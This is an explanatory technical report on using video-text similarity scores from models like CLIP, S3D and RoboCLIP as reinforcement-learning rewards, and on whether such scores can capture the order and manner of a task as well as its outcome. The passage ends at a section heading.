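# Video-language models as rewards for how a task is performed

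## What it means to reward how a task is done

A video-language model is a neural network that relates video clips to text. It can produce a video-text score, a number for how well a clip matches a sentence. Researchers use this score as a reward when they train robots and game-playing agents. This saves work because someone can type "close the drawer" instead of programming a test for closed drawers. Unlike a photograph, a clip shows the drawer moving. The score could therefore depend on how the drawer was closed as well as on whether it is closed, though the motion may not affect it.

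### Rewards and episodes

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that controls a robot, say) acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. After each action comes a reward, a single number, and training adjusts the policy so that the rewards of later attempts add up to more. Many tasks run in episodes: the robot starts in front of an open drawer, acts for a while and stops, and then the scene resets. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

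G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 when it closes and 0 at every other moment. This is a sparse reward, which the agent receives only on completing the task, so it gets no feedback until it closes the drawer by luck. Discounting also makes this reward favor speed. In Murphy's worked example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. If slamming the drawer saves two steps, it therefore earns a slightly higher discounted reward than closing it gently, although the designer may not have considered speed.

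### Three ways to close a drawer

Three example episodes all begin with a drawer open and end with it closed. In the first, the robot gently pushes the drawer shut. In the second, it slams the drawer. In the third, it closes the drawer, reopens it and closes it again. A reward could track any of four things about these episodes.

The end state is the condition of the scene when the episode stops. Here it is the same every time, provided that the slam has not knocked over a glass on top of the cabinet. (A toppled glass would be part of the end state too, so rough handling does sometimes leave evidence behind.)

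Progress is how far an execution has advanced towards its goal. For the drawer, one can measure it as the fraction of the way shut, from 0 to 1. Progress climbs slowly with the gentle push and steeply with the slam, while in the double closing it climbs to 1, falls back to 0 and climbs again. If the reward at each step is the gain in progress since the step before, and there is no discounting, all three episodes total exactly 1, because the robot loses a point by reopening the drawer and regains it by closing the drawer again. Reward designers use this cancellation in shaping terms, which are extra rewards that make learning faster. A shaping term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ measures how good a state is and s′ is the state that follows s, leaves the best policy unchanged. So a progress reward can help an agent learn to close drawers and still give the same return for all three ways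 of doing it.

Estimating progress from images has its own problems. *SRPO* (2025), a method for training robot control models, compares several kinds of progress reward on recorded episodes. On long tasks with several stages, rewards computed from pixels tended to rise sharply only in the final few frames, which makes them end-state rewards in practice. Parac and Ardon (2026) also warn in *RM-VLM* that a model judging a sequence of images may rate an image higher merely because it comes later. Such a model might give a high score well into an episode even though the robot has pulled the drawer open again and progress is back at zero.

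Order is the sequence in which events happen. If the instruction is "close the drawer, then switch off the lamp", doing the two steps in either order leaves the drawer closed and the lamp off, but only one order follows the instruction. This example isolates order better than the double closing, which differs from the single push partly in order but also contains more events. Order also matters within a single action. A clip of a drawer closing, played backwards, has exactly the same frames but shows a drawer opening.

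Manner is how the robot carries out an action when the end state is the same: the path, speed, force, gait or care. The push and the slam involve the same events in the same order but differ in manner. The slam's steeper progress curve reflects some of that difference, but a kick that shuts the drawer in the same time as a push would have a similar curve despite its different manner. Force is even harder to judge from video, because a camera records it only indirectly, through a rebound or a rattle.

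### What one frame leaves out

Many tasks can be judged from the last frame alone. If the only goal is a closed drawer, a picture of the closed drawer is enough to show success, and a judge learns nothing more of use from the rest of the episode.

Running, by contrast, can't be identified from a single frame, because it consists of alternating leg movements and any one frame could show somebody balancing on one foot in an odd position. Similarly, a spoon halfway through stirring a pot looks like one left there. A single frame also can't show whether a robot did "A, then B", for the reason given in the lamp example. A final frame can sometimes show that a robot failed to act "without spilling", since a puddle may still be there, but the robot may also have wiped it up or spilled out of the camera's view.

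A reward that depends on the history of the episode, and not just on the current state and action, is called non-Markovian. Most reinforcement-learning methods assume Markovian rewards. *DeepDFA* (2026) illustrates the problem using a navigation task inspired by Minecraft, in which the agent has to visit items on a map. The current image shows which item the agent is standing on, but not which items it has already visited.

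A standard fix for rewards that depend on history is to add a memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) does this with a small automaton that moves between states as events occur. In its example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without breaking the decorations along the way. The machine starts in one state and switches to a second when the agent picks up the coffee. Reaching the office earns a reward of 1 in the second state and nothing in the first, and stepping on a decoration ends the episode without reward. The reward depends on history if only the agent's position is tracked, but it becomes Markovian once the machine's state is tracked too.

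The same device works if the instruction is to close the drawer, open it and close it again. A machine with four states (not yet closed, closed once, reopened, finished) gives the reward when it enters the last state. The sight of a closed drawer therefore leads to a reward after the second closing but not after the first.

Checking whether steps happen in the right order may not require video, only still images and a memory. Parac and Ardon have a language model write the reward machine from a task description and a vision-language model label individual images. The reward machine keeps the history, so the vision-language model never has to interpret a sequence. In their experiments on grid navigation, robot manipulation and collecting objects in 3D, the method had higher success rates than earlier rewards based on vision-language models. It is less suited to judging the manner in which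 a task is done, because a single image can show that a drawer is closed but generally not that it is moving too fast. Keeping a history of labels doesn't help if the images never provided the label needed.

The full state of a simulated drawer includes its speed, so a programmer with access to the simulator could penalise a slam as it happens, without any memory of earlier states. A single image doesn't show speed. Two frames taken a known time apart provide some of that information, which is the most direct argument for scoring clips instead of single images.

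### How a model turns a sentence into a score

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from an image, a clip or a piece of text. Training arranges the vectors so that inputs with related meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure of agreement between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The lengths of the vectors drop out.

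Contrastive training teaches a model to represent a picture of a drawer and the words "a drawer" as vectors that point in similar directions. The best-known example is CLIP, an image-text model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N images and their N captions, then raises the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 real pairs, so each step also included more than a billion wrong ones.

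Video models work the same way, with clips in place of images. One network embeds the clip and another embeds the caption. These models are typically used for search. *Fine-Tuning Video-Text Contrastive Model for Primate Behavior Retrieval from Unlabeled Raw Videos* (2025), for example, adapts one to find particular animal behaviours in raw footage. The choice of mismatched pairs matters because, if every wrong caption comes from an unrelated video, the model can find the right one just by recognising the setting, such as a kitchen. *HowTo100M* (2019), which learned from narrated YouTube clips, therefore drew half of its mismatched pairs from within the same video, so that recognising the setting would not be enough.

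Even so, this training only requires the embedding to hold enough detail to pick the right caption out of the batch. Few captions distinguish a gentle push from a firm one, and when they don't, the embedding need not preserve the difference. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cites a benchmark result consistent with this. Contrastive tuning on physics material improved a model's matching of videos to text but made physical quantities harder to recover from the model's features.

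### The single-frame baseline

A single-frame reward is computed from one image, with no access to what came before. VLM-RM is a clear example, and its simplicity makes it a useful baseline. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP without further training. They described the task in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and at every step rewarded the agent with the cosine similarity between that sentence and the current image.

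They used this to train a simulated humanoid on eight tasks. One of the researchers watched 100 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success if the robot did what the sentence described for at least half of the time steps. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits, 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for standing on one leg and standing with crossed arms.

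These tasks are mostly poses, which a single image can show, and the failures have nothing to do with time either. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not tell crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make balancing on one leg impossible in the simulator. Kneeling worked only with the largest of the four CLIP models they tried; the other three had a 0% success rate. It also depended on the scene's appearance, with a success rate of 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% with a better camera angle as well. A reward based on video can fail in all of these ways too, so if it fails to reward manner, the cause is not necessarily a failure to perceive motion.

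The success criterion does not cover how the robot got to its knees. A humanoid that lowers itself carefully and one that lets itself fall both succeed if they then stay down, and the one that falls starts collecting high kneeling scores sooner. Adding up single-frame scores over an episode does not help, since the undiscounted total is the same whatever order the frames are in. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MVR* that on a task like running, the agent does best by repeatedly returning to whichever pose best matches the word "running". Rocamonde and colleagues kept to tasks with a goal state for this kind of reason, and named video encoders as a way to go beyond such tasks.

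Replacing the image with a clip is a small technical change. The model embeds the clip and the sentence, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. RoboCLIP trains robots with this score as a trajectory-level reward, a single number given at the end of each episode. It is much less clear whether the score reflects the end state, the progress, the order or the manner. A clip of a drawer being slammed ends with the drawer closed, so a model could match it to "gently close the drawer" from the last half-second alone. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) separates supervision of outcomes from supervision of the process, and remarks that much earlier work judged only outcomes even where the model had access to the whole trajectory.

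## What a video-text score can register in principle

The way a model combines frames limits what its score can depend on. If rearranging a clip's frames never changes the score, no training can make the score favor one order of events over another. Even when frame order can affect the score, the model may have learned nothing about order. Most video-text models average the frames, run filters across neighbouring frames, or use a transformer that marks each frame's position.

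### Averaging frames

The simplest way to score a clip with an image model such as CLIP is to embed its frames separately and average the embeddings. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2021) tried this for video search in *CLIP4Clip*. They took one frame per second and scored each clip by the cosine similarity between its average embedding and the sentence's embedding.

This score is order-blind, meaning that rearranging the frames does not change it. The two-line proof is the author's own. Let x₁, …, x_T be the frame embeddings, x̄ their average, w the sentence's embedding and π any rearrangement of the frames.

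(1/T) Σ x_π(t) = (1/T) Σ x_t = x̄, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

The score cos(w, x̄) depends on the clip only through x̄, so every rearrangement has the same score.

A clip of a drawer closing therefore scores exactly as high as the same clip played backwards, whatever the sentence.

Suppose three frames have similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 to the sentence "a closed drawer". Their average is 0.4 whatever their order. An average can't exceed its largest term, so an agent that maximises it does best by reaching the 0.9 pose as fast as possible and holding it, which brings the average close to 0.9. How the agent reaches that pose affects the average only through the low-scoring frames along the way.

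CLIP4Clip's score differs slightly from this average because the cosine also divides by the length of x̄. Suppose two poses each have a similarity of 0.9 to "running", but their embeddings deviate from the sentence's in opposite directions (again the author's own example). The deviations cancel in the average, and dividing by its length raises the score to 1. An agent would then score higher by using both poses than by holding either one, which seems right for running. But it would score just as well by holding one pose for the first half of the episode and the other for the second half as by alternating between them.

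Other ways of pooling separately embedded frames don't depend on frame order either. *Clipstral* (2026), a model that embeds images, video and text, keeps the largest value of each feature across 16 frames, which worked better for video search than averaging. The largest value is the same in any order, though Clipstral also has an encoder that relates the frames to one another before this step. *A CLIP-Hitchhiker's Guide to Long Video Retrieval* (Bain, Nagrani and colleagues, 2022) uses a weighted average that gives more weight to frames that match the query better. Each frame keeps its weight when the frames are rearranged, so the result stays the same.

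### Filters across frames

A convolution slides a small filter across its input and does the same calculation at every position. In an image network, the filter covers a patch of pixels. In a 3D convolution, it also covers several successive frames, so its output can depend on what changed between them.

A simple filter shows that this is enough to tell forwards from backwards, even if the model averages the filter's outputs afterwards. Each frame is represented by one number for how far the drawer is shut, from 0 to 1. The filter subtracts each frame's number from the next one's and replaces negative results with 0. This replacement, called ReLU, is standard in neural networks and follows the convolutions in the code that TensorFlow (2018) published for a version of S3D, the network described below. If the drawer closes over three frames, with values 0, 0.5 and 1, the outputs are 0.5 and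 0.5, which average 0.5. When the same frames are played backwards, both differences are −0.5, so the outputs are 0 and 0, which average 0.

The table applies a few such filters to four-frame versions of the drawer episodes. The last column subtracts 0.5 from each difference before the ReLU, so only fast closing gives a nonzero value. The examples and arithmetic are original to this report.

| Clip | Frames | Average frame | Average difference | Average after ReLU | Average, fast closing only |
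|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Slam | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Gentle push, reversed | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.5 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed, reopened, closed | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

All four clips have the same average frame. Without ReLU, the average difference depends only on the first and last frames because the frames in between cancel, as they do in an undiscounted progress reward. With ReLU, the filter adds up all the closing movement, so it can distinguish the double closing from the single push. It also needs the threshold to distinguish the push from the slam. None of these filters would make a good reward on its own, since an agent could get more reward from the last two by repeatedly opening and closing the drawer.

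*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses S3D, a full-sized network of this kind, to compute rewards for robots. *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2017) introduced S3D, which splits each 3D filter of an earlier network, I3D, into a filter over space followed by a filter over time. This change cut the parameter count from 12.06 million to 8.77 million and made the network slightly more accurate.

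Miech, Alayrac and colleagues trained the version in RoboCLIP from scratch on 120 million pairs of clips and narrations from HowTo100M, the collection of narrated YouTube clips (*End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos*, 2019). Each clip has 32 frames and lasts 3.2 seconds. The network reduces the clip to four time steps, each with a 6 × 6 grid of locations, averages over all of them, and converts the result into an embedding of 512 numbers. According to the page for the released model, *S3D HowTo100M*, the score is the dot product of this embedding and the sentence's, which is cosine similarity without dividing by the vectors' lengths.

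Frame order can affect S3D's score even though the final averaging discards the order of the four time steps, because it has already affected what each step contains. A step's temporal receptive field is the number of input frames it can depend on. The first filter covers 7 frames, and the layers above it extend this to 11, 19, 23, 63, 67 and finally 99 frames (author's calculation from the filter sizes in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.video.s3d*). *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (2017) also gives 99 frames for I3D, the network it introduced. S3D's clips have only 32 frames, so each of the four steps can depend on the entire clip, and both shuffling and reversing the frames can change the score.

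But the text half of the model ignores word order. It converts each word into a vector separately and keeps the largest value of each feature across the words. "Push the cup from left to right" and "push the cup from right to left" contain the same words, so they have identical embeddings, and any clip scores the same with both. So do "close the drawer, then open it" and "open the drawer, then close it". The score therefore can't reward an order that the instruction specifies only through its word order, even if the video half encodes order well. (This is the author's inference.) Using a video demonstration instead of an instruction avoids the problem, because the video half embeds both the demonstration and the robot's clip.

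### Position codes

A transformer relates frames to one another through attention, which updates each frame's vector by adding a weighted mix of all the frames' vectors, with weights that depend on the vectors' contents. Without information about frame order, rearranging the frames would only rearrange the outputs, and their average would stay the same. Designers therefore give each position in the sequence its own vector, called a position code, and add it to the embedding of the frame in that position.

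If the frames are averaged immediately after the position codes are added, the result doesn't depend on frame order, because the average of x_t + p_t is always x̄ + p̄. For order to matter, the layers between the addition and the averaging have to combine each frame's content with its position. Multiplication is a simple way to do this, though a real transformer learns a more complicated combination. With position codes of −1, 0 and 1, the closing drawer (0, 0.5, 1) gives products of 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.33, while the opening drawer (1, 0.5, 0) gives −1, 0 and 0, which average −0.33. So shuffling or reversing the frames can change this kind of score as well.

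CLIP4Clip also comes in a version with a position-coded transformer, which does about as well as plain averaging on MSR-VTT, a standard test of video search. In the original results, the transformer ranked the right video first for 42.0% of queries, against 42.1% for averaging. When Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) retrained both versions for *Static Content First, Dynamics on Top*, the figures were 44.2% and 43.4%. The transformer had a much larger advantage on Something-Something, a collection of short clips of simple actions, with queries such as "throwing something against something" that don't name the objects. It ranked the right video first for 78.5% of these queries, against 51.9% for averaging. There were only 174 queries, but the gap is far larger than the variation between training runs. Part of the advantage comes from the order of the frames, since reversing the clips lowered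 the transformer's success rate by about 40 percentage points.

Choosing the right frames was no substitute for relating them to one another, since, as Oyama and colleagues point out, no single frame shows a change. X-Pool, which weights frames by how well they match the query, beat plain averaging on all six tests whose queries mostly describe appearance, but reached only 55.9% on the action queries.

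A transformer may make poor use of the frame order it has access to because the frames of a clip are so alike that their average holds most of the content, and the changes over time are small deviations from it. In one transformer, the layers added nearly the same correction to every frame. Subtracting the clip's average before the transformer raised that model's success on the action queries from 75.3% to 82.2%.

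The type of pooling matters when choosing a reward model. MineCLIP, which scores Minecraft play, comes in one version that pools by averaging and another that pools with a transformer. Only the transformer version could reward events for happening in the right order within a clip.

### How much the ending counts

A score that ignores order may still depend heavily on the end of a clip, if that is where the result appears. Take a 32-frame clip in which each frame has a similarity of 0.2 to the instruction while the drawer is open and 0.9 once it is closed. (The numbers here are the author's own illustrations.) If a slow push closes the drawer just in time for the last four frames, the average is

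(28 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.9) / 32 = 0.29,

which is not much more than the 0.20 for a drawer that stays open. Averaging has diluted the ending. If a slam closes the drawer after four frames and the robot then waits, the average is 0.81. An averaged score thus measures how long the result is in view, and it favors the slam even if the instruction was "gently close the drawer", unless the frames of the slam themselves match the instruction less well.

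*An Empirical Study of Excitation and Aggregation Design Adaptions in CLIP4Clip* (2024) reports the same dilution in real footage. In its MSR-VTT examples, with 12 to 32 frames per clip, the averaged frames always matched the caption less well than the best single frame.

If the score is the similarity of the best frame, the slow push and the slam both score 0.9, and so would a robot that closed the drawer for a single frame and opened it again. Giving more weight to frames that match the sentence better can produce a score anywhere between the plain average and the best frame's similarity. The weights are commonly proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is a frame's similarity and the temperature τ sets how selective the weighting is. For the slow push, τ = 0.1 puts 99% of the weight on the last four frames and gives a score of 0.90. With τ = 1, those frames get 22% of the weight, and the score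 is 0.36.

Networks can also learn to concentrate on one moment without using the query. On the Something-Something clips, a model that Oyama and colleagues trained put an average of 49% of its weight on one of 12 frames. If that were the last frame, with a similarity of 0.9 while the other eleven had 0.2, the weighted similarity would be 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a plain average. But in their examples, the frame with the most weight shows the push itself, so the weight doesn't always concentrate on the result.

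In S3D, the operations after the final averaging are linear, so the score is the average of four scores, one for each time step. These scores have no upper limit, because the dot product doesn't divide by the vectors' lengths. The last time step contributes 40% of the total if the four scores are 1, 1, 1 and 2, and 77% if they are 1, 1, 1 and 10. A closed drawer at the end of the video could therefore outweigh everything before it if it produces a strong enough response.

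### What frame sampling removes

No model can register an event that none of its frames show. *ViFCLIP* (2026) takes 8 frames from each video, Oyama and colleagues mostly take up to 12, *Clipstral* takes 16 and S3D takes 32. Robot episodes are usually longer. Sontakke and colleagues record 128 steps and reduce them to 32 frames for S3D. If they keep every fourth step, an event visible for up to three steps can fall between two frames and be missed. If the frames are evenly spaced, the longest event that can be missed in the same episode is 7 steps with 16 frames, 10 steps with 12 frames and 15 steps with 8 frames (the author's arithmetic). A gripper that briefly knocks against a glass, or a drawer that rebounds after a slam, could easily fit into such a gap, depending on how much time each step represents.

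Sampling also hides differences in speed. If the model gets every fourth step, a drawer that closes in one step and a drawer that closes in three can both look open in one frame and closed in the next. The frames then show only that the drawer closed within four steps. Regular movements can disappear. If a robot's legs complete a stride every four steps, they are in the same position in every sampled frame, and the robot appears to glide.

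Taking a fixed number of frames from episodes of different lengths removes even more information. A push that fills a 128-step episode and a push at twice the speed that fills a 64-step episode can produce the same 32 images, leaving the model with no information about which was faster. Frame spacing can also distort speed. S3D learned from clips with 10 frames per second, so if it receives 32 frames spread over a 12.8-second episode, the motion looks four times as fast as it was, and a gentle push may resemble a shove.

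Using consecutive frames avoids these distortions but covers much less of the episode. *Multimodal Contextualized Support for Enhancing Video Retrieval System* (2024) reports that the ViCLIP models it uses can encode only 8 consecutive frames. At 30 frames per second, that is about a quarter of a second, which may be enough to judge an impact but not to tell whether the robot closed the drawer before switching off the lamp.

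### Why training may not teach order

A network that can encode order and receives enough frames to do so still has to learn order from its training data. Captions mostly name objects, settings and results, and *Rethinking Video-Text Understanding* (2024) argues that models can usually match them to the right clips by recognising the objects. If one clip in a batch shows a cymbal and another a football, a model that can tell the two objects apart will have a small training loss even if it has learned nothing about drumming or kicking. Many video-text models also start from CLIP, which already recognises objects well, so there is little loss left for training to reduce.

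A model can reach a very low contrastive loss without telling opening from closing, as a rough calculation made for this report shows. The usual loss for a clip is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption. Guessing among 512 captions gives a loss of log 512 = 6.24. A model that recognises objects perfectly but can't tell opening from closing would have a loss close to 0 for most clips. Its loss would rise to log 2 = 0.69 when the batch also contains the opposite action with the same object, such as "open the drawer" alongside "close the drawer". If this happens to one clip in a hundred, the average loss is about 0.007. Recognising objects has then removed 99.9% of the original loss, so learning the direction of actions can reduce it by only the remaining 0.1%.

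More mismatched pairs that differ only in the action would strengthen this signal, but some training sets have hardly any. *Learning text-to-video retrieval from image captioning* (2024) describes a method that trains on captions an image model generated from single frames. Such a caption can describe a drawer as half open, but a single frame doesn't show whether the drawer is opening or closing.

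HowTo100M's narrators know what they are doing in the video, but roughly half of the narrations don't match what is on screen at that moment, because people often describe a step before or after they do it. Miech and colleagues therefore treated several narrations from around the time of a clip, usually five, as possible matches and trained the model to match the group as a whole. This made the model considerably better at finding videos. It may also have weakened the training signal for order, since "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" can both count as matches for one clip if the narrator says them a few seconds apart. They also took their mismatched pairs from the other clips in the batch, whereas the original HowTo100M model deliberately included mismatched pairs from the same video.

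Their experiments with the text half of the model are consistent with this. Several networks that take word order into account, including a transformer, did worse at finding videos than the simple one that ignores it. In a search of cooking videos, the right clip was among the top ten results for 35.0% of queries with the simple network and 26.7% with the transformer. Miech and colleagues conclude that matching the main keywords is enough most of the time.

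This argument doesn't prove that S3D ignores movement. The model found the individual steps of a task within an instructional video better than earlier methods that used human labels. Steps of the same task often share a kitchen and many objects, so the setting alone is unlikely to explain this result, though changes in the objects' appearance might.

Whether a video model learns the direction of time can depend more on its training data than on its architecture. When Xie and colleagues reversed test clips, I3D's accuracy stayed at 71.1% on Kinetics, a collection of everyday activities, but fell from 45.8% to 15.2% on Something-Something, where pushing left and pushing right are separate categories. The architecture was able to learn the direction of time, but apparently didn't need it to classify Kinetics clips.

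Researchers can also use the training loss to make a model sensitive to frame order. *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (2026), which studies models that guess the verb from the object, adds a penalty when a clip and its reversal have similar features. A second penalty discourages confident guesses about the verb when the frames are shuffled. The S3D model in RoboCLIP was trained without such penalties.

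## Training robots from one sentence or one video

RoboCLIP uses S3D to score how well a recording of a robot's attempt matches a sentence or a demonstration video, and uses that score as the reward. Sontakke and colleagues report that some agents copied the style of the demonstration as well as its result. If so, the scores partly reflected how the task was performed, even though little in S3D's training required it to detect movement. There is little evidence for this, and other researchers have mostly had poor results with the method on other tasks.

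### One number per episode

From each 128-step episode, RoboCLIP takes 32 frames, cropped to 250 × 250 pixels. S3D, whose weights stay frozen, encodes this clip as a vector zᵛ. It also encodes the task description, either a sentence or another clip, as a vector zᵈ. If T is the last step, the reward at step t is

r(t) = 0 for t ≠ T, and r(T) = zᵈ · zᵛ.

The agent's learning algorithm, PPO (a standard method), has to find by trial and error which of the 128 actions raised this one number, whereas VLM-RM gives feedback at every step.

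Discounting makes an ordinary sparse reward favor finishing the task quickly. RoboCLIP always gives its reward at the last step, so if all episodes have the same length, discounting reduces it equally whether the robot closes the drawer early or late. Any preference for fast or slow movement then has to come from S3D.

The policy acts on the simulator's record of where the arm and the objects are, and only the reward depends on images. So when an agent fails to learn, the cause is more likely to be the reward or the search for good actions than a failure to perceive the scene.

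### Training from a sentence

Sontakke and colleagues tested RoboCLIP with one sentence for each of three tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The sentences were "robot closing green drawer", "robot pushing red button" and, for a door-closing task, "robot closing black box". They compared RoboCLIP with GAIL and AIRL, two methods that learn a reward from demonstrations. Both train a second network to distinguish the demonstrator's states from the agent's, and reward the agent for states that this network misclassifies as the demonstrator's.

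RoboCLIP's agents earned more than twice as much of the true task reward as the other agents, before any training on that reward, and they completed the tasks. But GAIL and AIRL had only one demonstration each, and Sontakke and colleagues describe these methods as data-hungry. The result shows that a network pretrained on millions of clips can be more useful than one that has to learn from a single recording, but it leaves open whether the pretrained network's knowledge of movement made the difference.

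Training ran for a fixed number of steps, and the researchers then kept the policy with the highest true task reward. They list this as a limitation because a real robot would have no such reward, and a person would have to monitor its progress.

Each of the three sentences names an action, an object and a color, but not how to perform the action. A firm shove in the right place would complete any of the tasks. The experiment does not show whether adding "gently" would change what the agent learns.

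Another check comes closer to testing whether S3D recognises actions. Sontakke and colleagues recorded ten videos per task, with varying degrees of success, and measured how well each caption's scores correlated with the true reward. The correct caption had the highest correlation for every task. The plotted captions describe closing a green drawer, opening a green drawer, pushing a red button and turning a faucet. Only the two drawer captions share an object, so only telling those two apart requires more than recognising objects. Even then, it may be enough to recognise whether the drawer ends up open or closed in successful videos.

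### The arc and the twirl

Describing a task in a sentence works only if the simulated scene looks enough like S3D's training videos. Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen, matches those videos poorly, so Sontakke and colleagues instead described each task with one video recorded in the same kitchen. The tasks involved a kettle, a sliding cabinet and a hinged cabinet. They measured success by how close the object got to its goal position, so moving the arm near an object without moving the object didn't count. RoboCLIP's agents learned all three tasks, while the GAIL and AIRL agents generally didn't interact with the objects.

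In the sliding-cabinet demonstration, the arm sweeps in a wide arc. The trained policy made a similar sweep, missed the cabinet, then adjusted its position to reach the handle. In the hinged-cabinet demonstration, the wrist twirls. The policy copied the twirl and missed the handle, but opened the cabinet by pushing near the hinge. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that S3D's embeddings encode such motions even when the simulated kitchen is too unfamiliar for them to capture what the scene means.

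The sweeping and twirling are RoboCLIP's best evidence that a video-text score can reward more than the end state. A direct reach would have opened either cabinet just as well, and the success measure doesn't depend on the hand, so the task itself gave the agent no reason to move that way. The failures are informative too, because the policies resembled the demonstrations even where that didn't help with the task.

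But the evidence is qualitative and comes from two tasks. Sontakke and colleagues show frames from the demonstrations and the policies side by side, without measuring the path of the arm or the rotation of the wrist. A stronger test would use two demonstrations that both end with the cabinet open, one with a twirl and one without, and compare the wrist movements of the agents trained on each. Without that comparison, we can't easily rule out that the agents would have made some of these movements anyway while exploring.

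Copying the arc also doesn't require the network to detect motion. An arm on a wide arc passes through positions it would never reach on a direct path, and each one is visible in a still image. Even a score based on an average of separately embedded frames, which ignores their order, could be higher for clips that contain those positions. The same is true for a wrist at unusual angles. The arc and the twirl are therefore evidence that the score can depend on the path, but weaker evidence that it depends on direction or order. Training an agent on the reversed demonstration would help separate these possibilities.

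### What a video specifies

The instruction "Open the cabinet" doesn't specify the path, speed or point of contact, while a video specifies all three, even if the person recording it never thought about them. The extra detail is useful if the arm takes a wide arc to avoid a shelf, but not if the arc is just the operator's habit. RoboCLIP has no way to mark which details matter. The twirl was probably unwanted, since opening a hinged cabinet doesn't require it.

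The demonstration video also specifies the camera angle, the lighting, the colors and the starting position of every object. If these are the same in all of the agent's clips, they add roughly the same amount to every score and do little harm. They matter more when the demonstration was recorded in a different setting.

A sentence could in principle specify one aspect of how a task is performed, such as "without twisting the wrist", and leave the rest to the robot. RoboCLIP's experiments don't test such a sentence, and all of its evidence about how a task is performed comes from comparing one video with another.

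One might hope to remove the unwanted details by adding demonstrations. If several people open the cabinet in different ways, whatever their videos have in common is more likely to be the point. RoboCLIP did worse with several demonstrations than with one, however, and the formula for its reward suggests why. For n demonstrations with embeddings zᵈ₁, …, zᵈₙ, the average score is

(1/n) Σ (zᵈᵢ · zᵛ) = ((1/n) Σ zᵈᵢ) · zᵛ.

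Averaging the scores is the same as comparing the agent's clip with the average of the demonstrations' embeddings. As Sontakke and colleagues point out, that average may not match any successful attempt. Scoring the clip against each demonstration and keeping only the best match would avoid the averaging, but would also keep that demonstration's quirks.

### Borrowed and edited videos

The demonstration can be an animation or a video of a person instead of a robot. For three other experiments in Meta-World, Sontakke and colleagues used animated clips of a hand pushing a red button and opening a green drawer, and a phone video of a person opening a fridge. Before any training on the true reward, agents trained with these videos did two to three times as well as GAIL and AIRL agents, which again had one expert demonstration each.

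A human hand and a robot arm look so different that matching poses can't easily explain this result. Matching objects might explain part of it. The animated drawer is green, like the simulated one, and a clip that ends with an open green drawer may score well no matter how the drawer was opened.

When no video of the right task is available, the researchers edit the embedding of another one. They had a video of a robot pushing a button and wanted an agent to close a drawer, so they computed

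zᵈ = z(button video) − z("red button") + z("green drawer").

Since the reward is a dot product, it splits into three scores. The agent gets more reward for resembling the button video and for matching "green drawer", and less for matching "red button". Neither phrase mentions closing, so the pushing has to come from the video. Before fine-tuning, the agent trained on this reward did better than one trained on a sentence alone, and even better than one trained on the task's own dense reward. This suggests that S3D's embedding of the button video captures something about the action that transfers to another object. This result comes from only one task, though, and what transfers could be as simple as an outstretched arm.

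On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a faucet, policies trained on sentences or videos from other sources sometimes approached the object without finishing the task. Fine-tuning them on a single robot demonstration raised their task reward by about 200%. The demonstration included the robot's actions, which neither a sentence nor a video supplies, so the final success on these tasks did not come from the video-text score alone.

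### What the ablations separate

Sontakke and colleagues tested whether video is necessary by replacing S3D with CLIP, which scored only the last image of each episode against a sentence. The resulting agents did very poorly. The researchers think this is because CLIP recognises the objects in an image but has no information about motion or whether the task was completed.

That may be true, but switching to CLIP changed more than the number of frames. CLIP is a different network trained on different data. In Sontakke and colleagues' chart of the result, the other agents learned from video demonstrations, so the form of the task description also changed. CLIP may also have struggled with the simulator's graphics, as it did with the kneeling humanoid. A single image often shows whether a drawer is closed, so a lack of information about time can't fully explain a failure on such tasks.

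A cleaner ablation would keep S3D and the video demonstration but give the network 32 copies of the last frame. Another would shuffle the 32 frames of each episode. If agents still learned to open the cabinet but without the twirl, that would be good evidence that the score depended on motion to capture how the task was performed.

The researchers also tried an S3D network with random weights, because even untrained networks can respond similarly to similar images and so provide a usable reward. With one demonstration from the same simulator, the pretrained network gave a better training signal than the random one. So pretraining matters, but it teaches the network about both motion and appearance, and we can't tell from this comparison which of them helps.

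### Later tests of RoboCLIP

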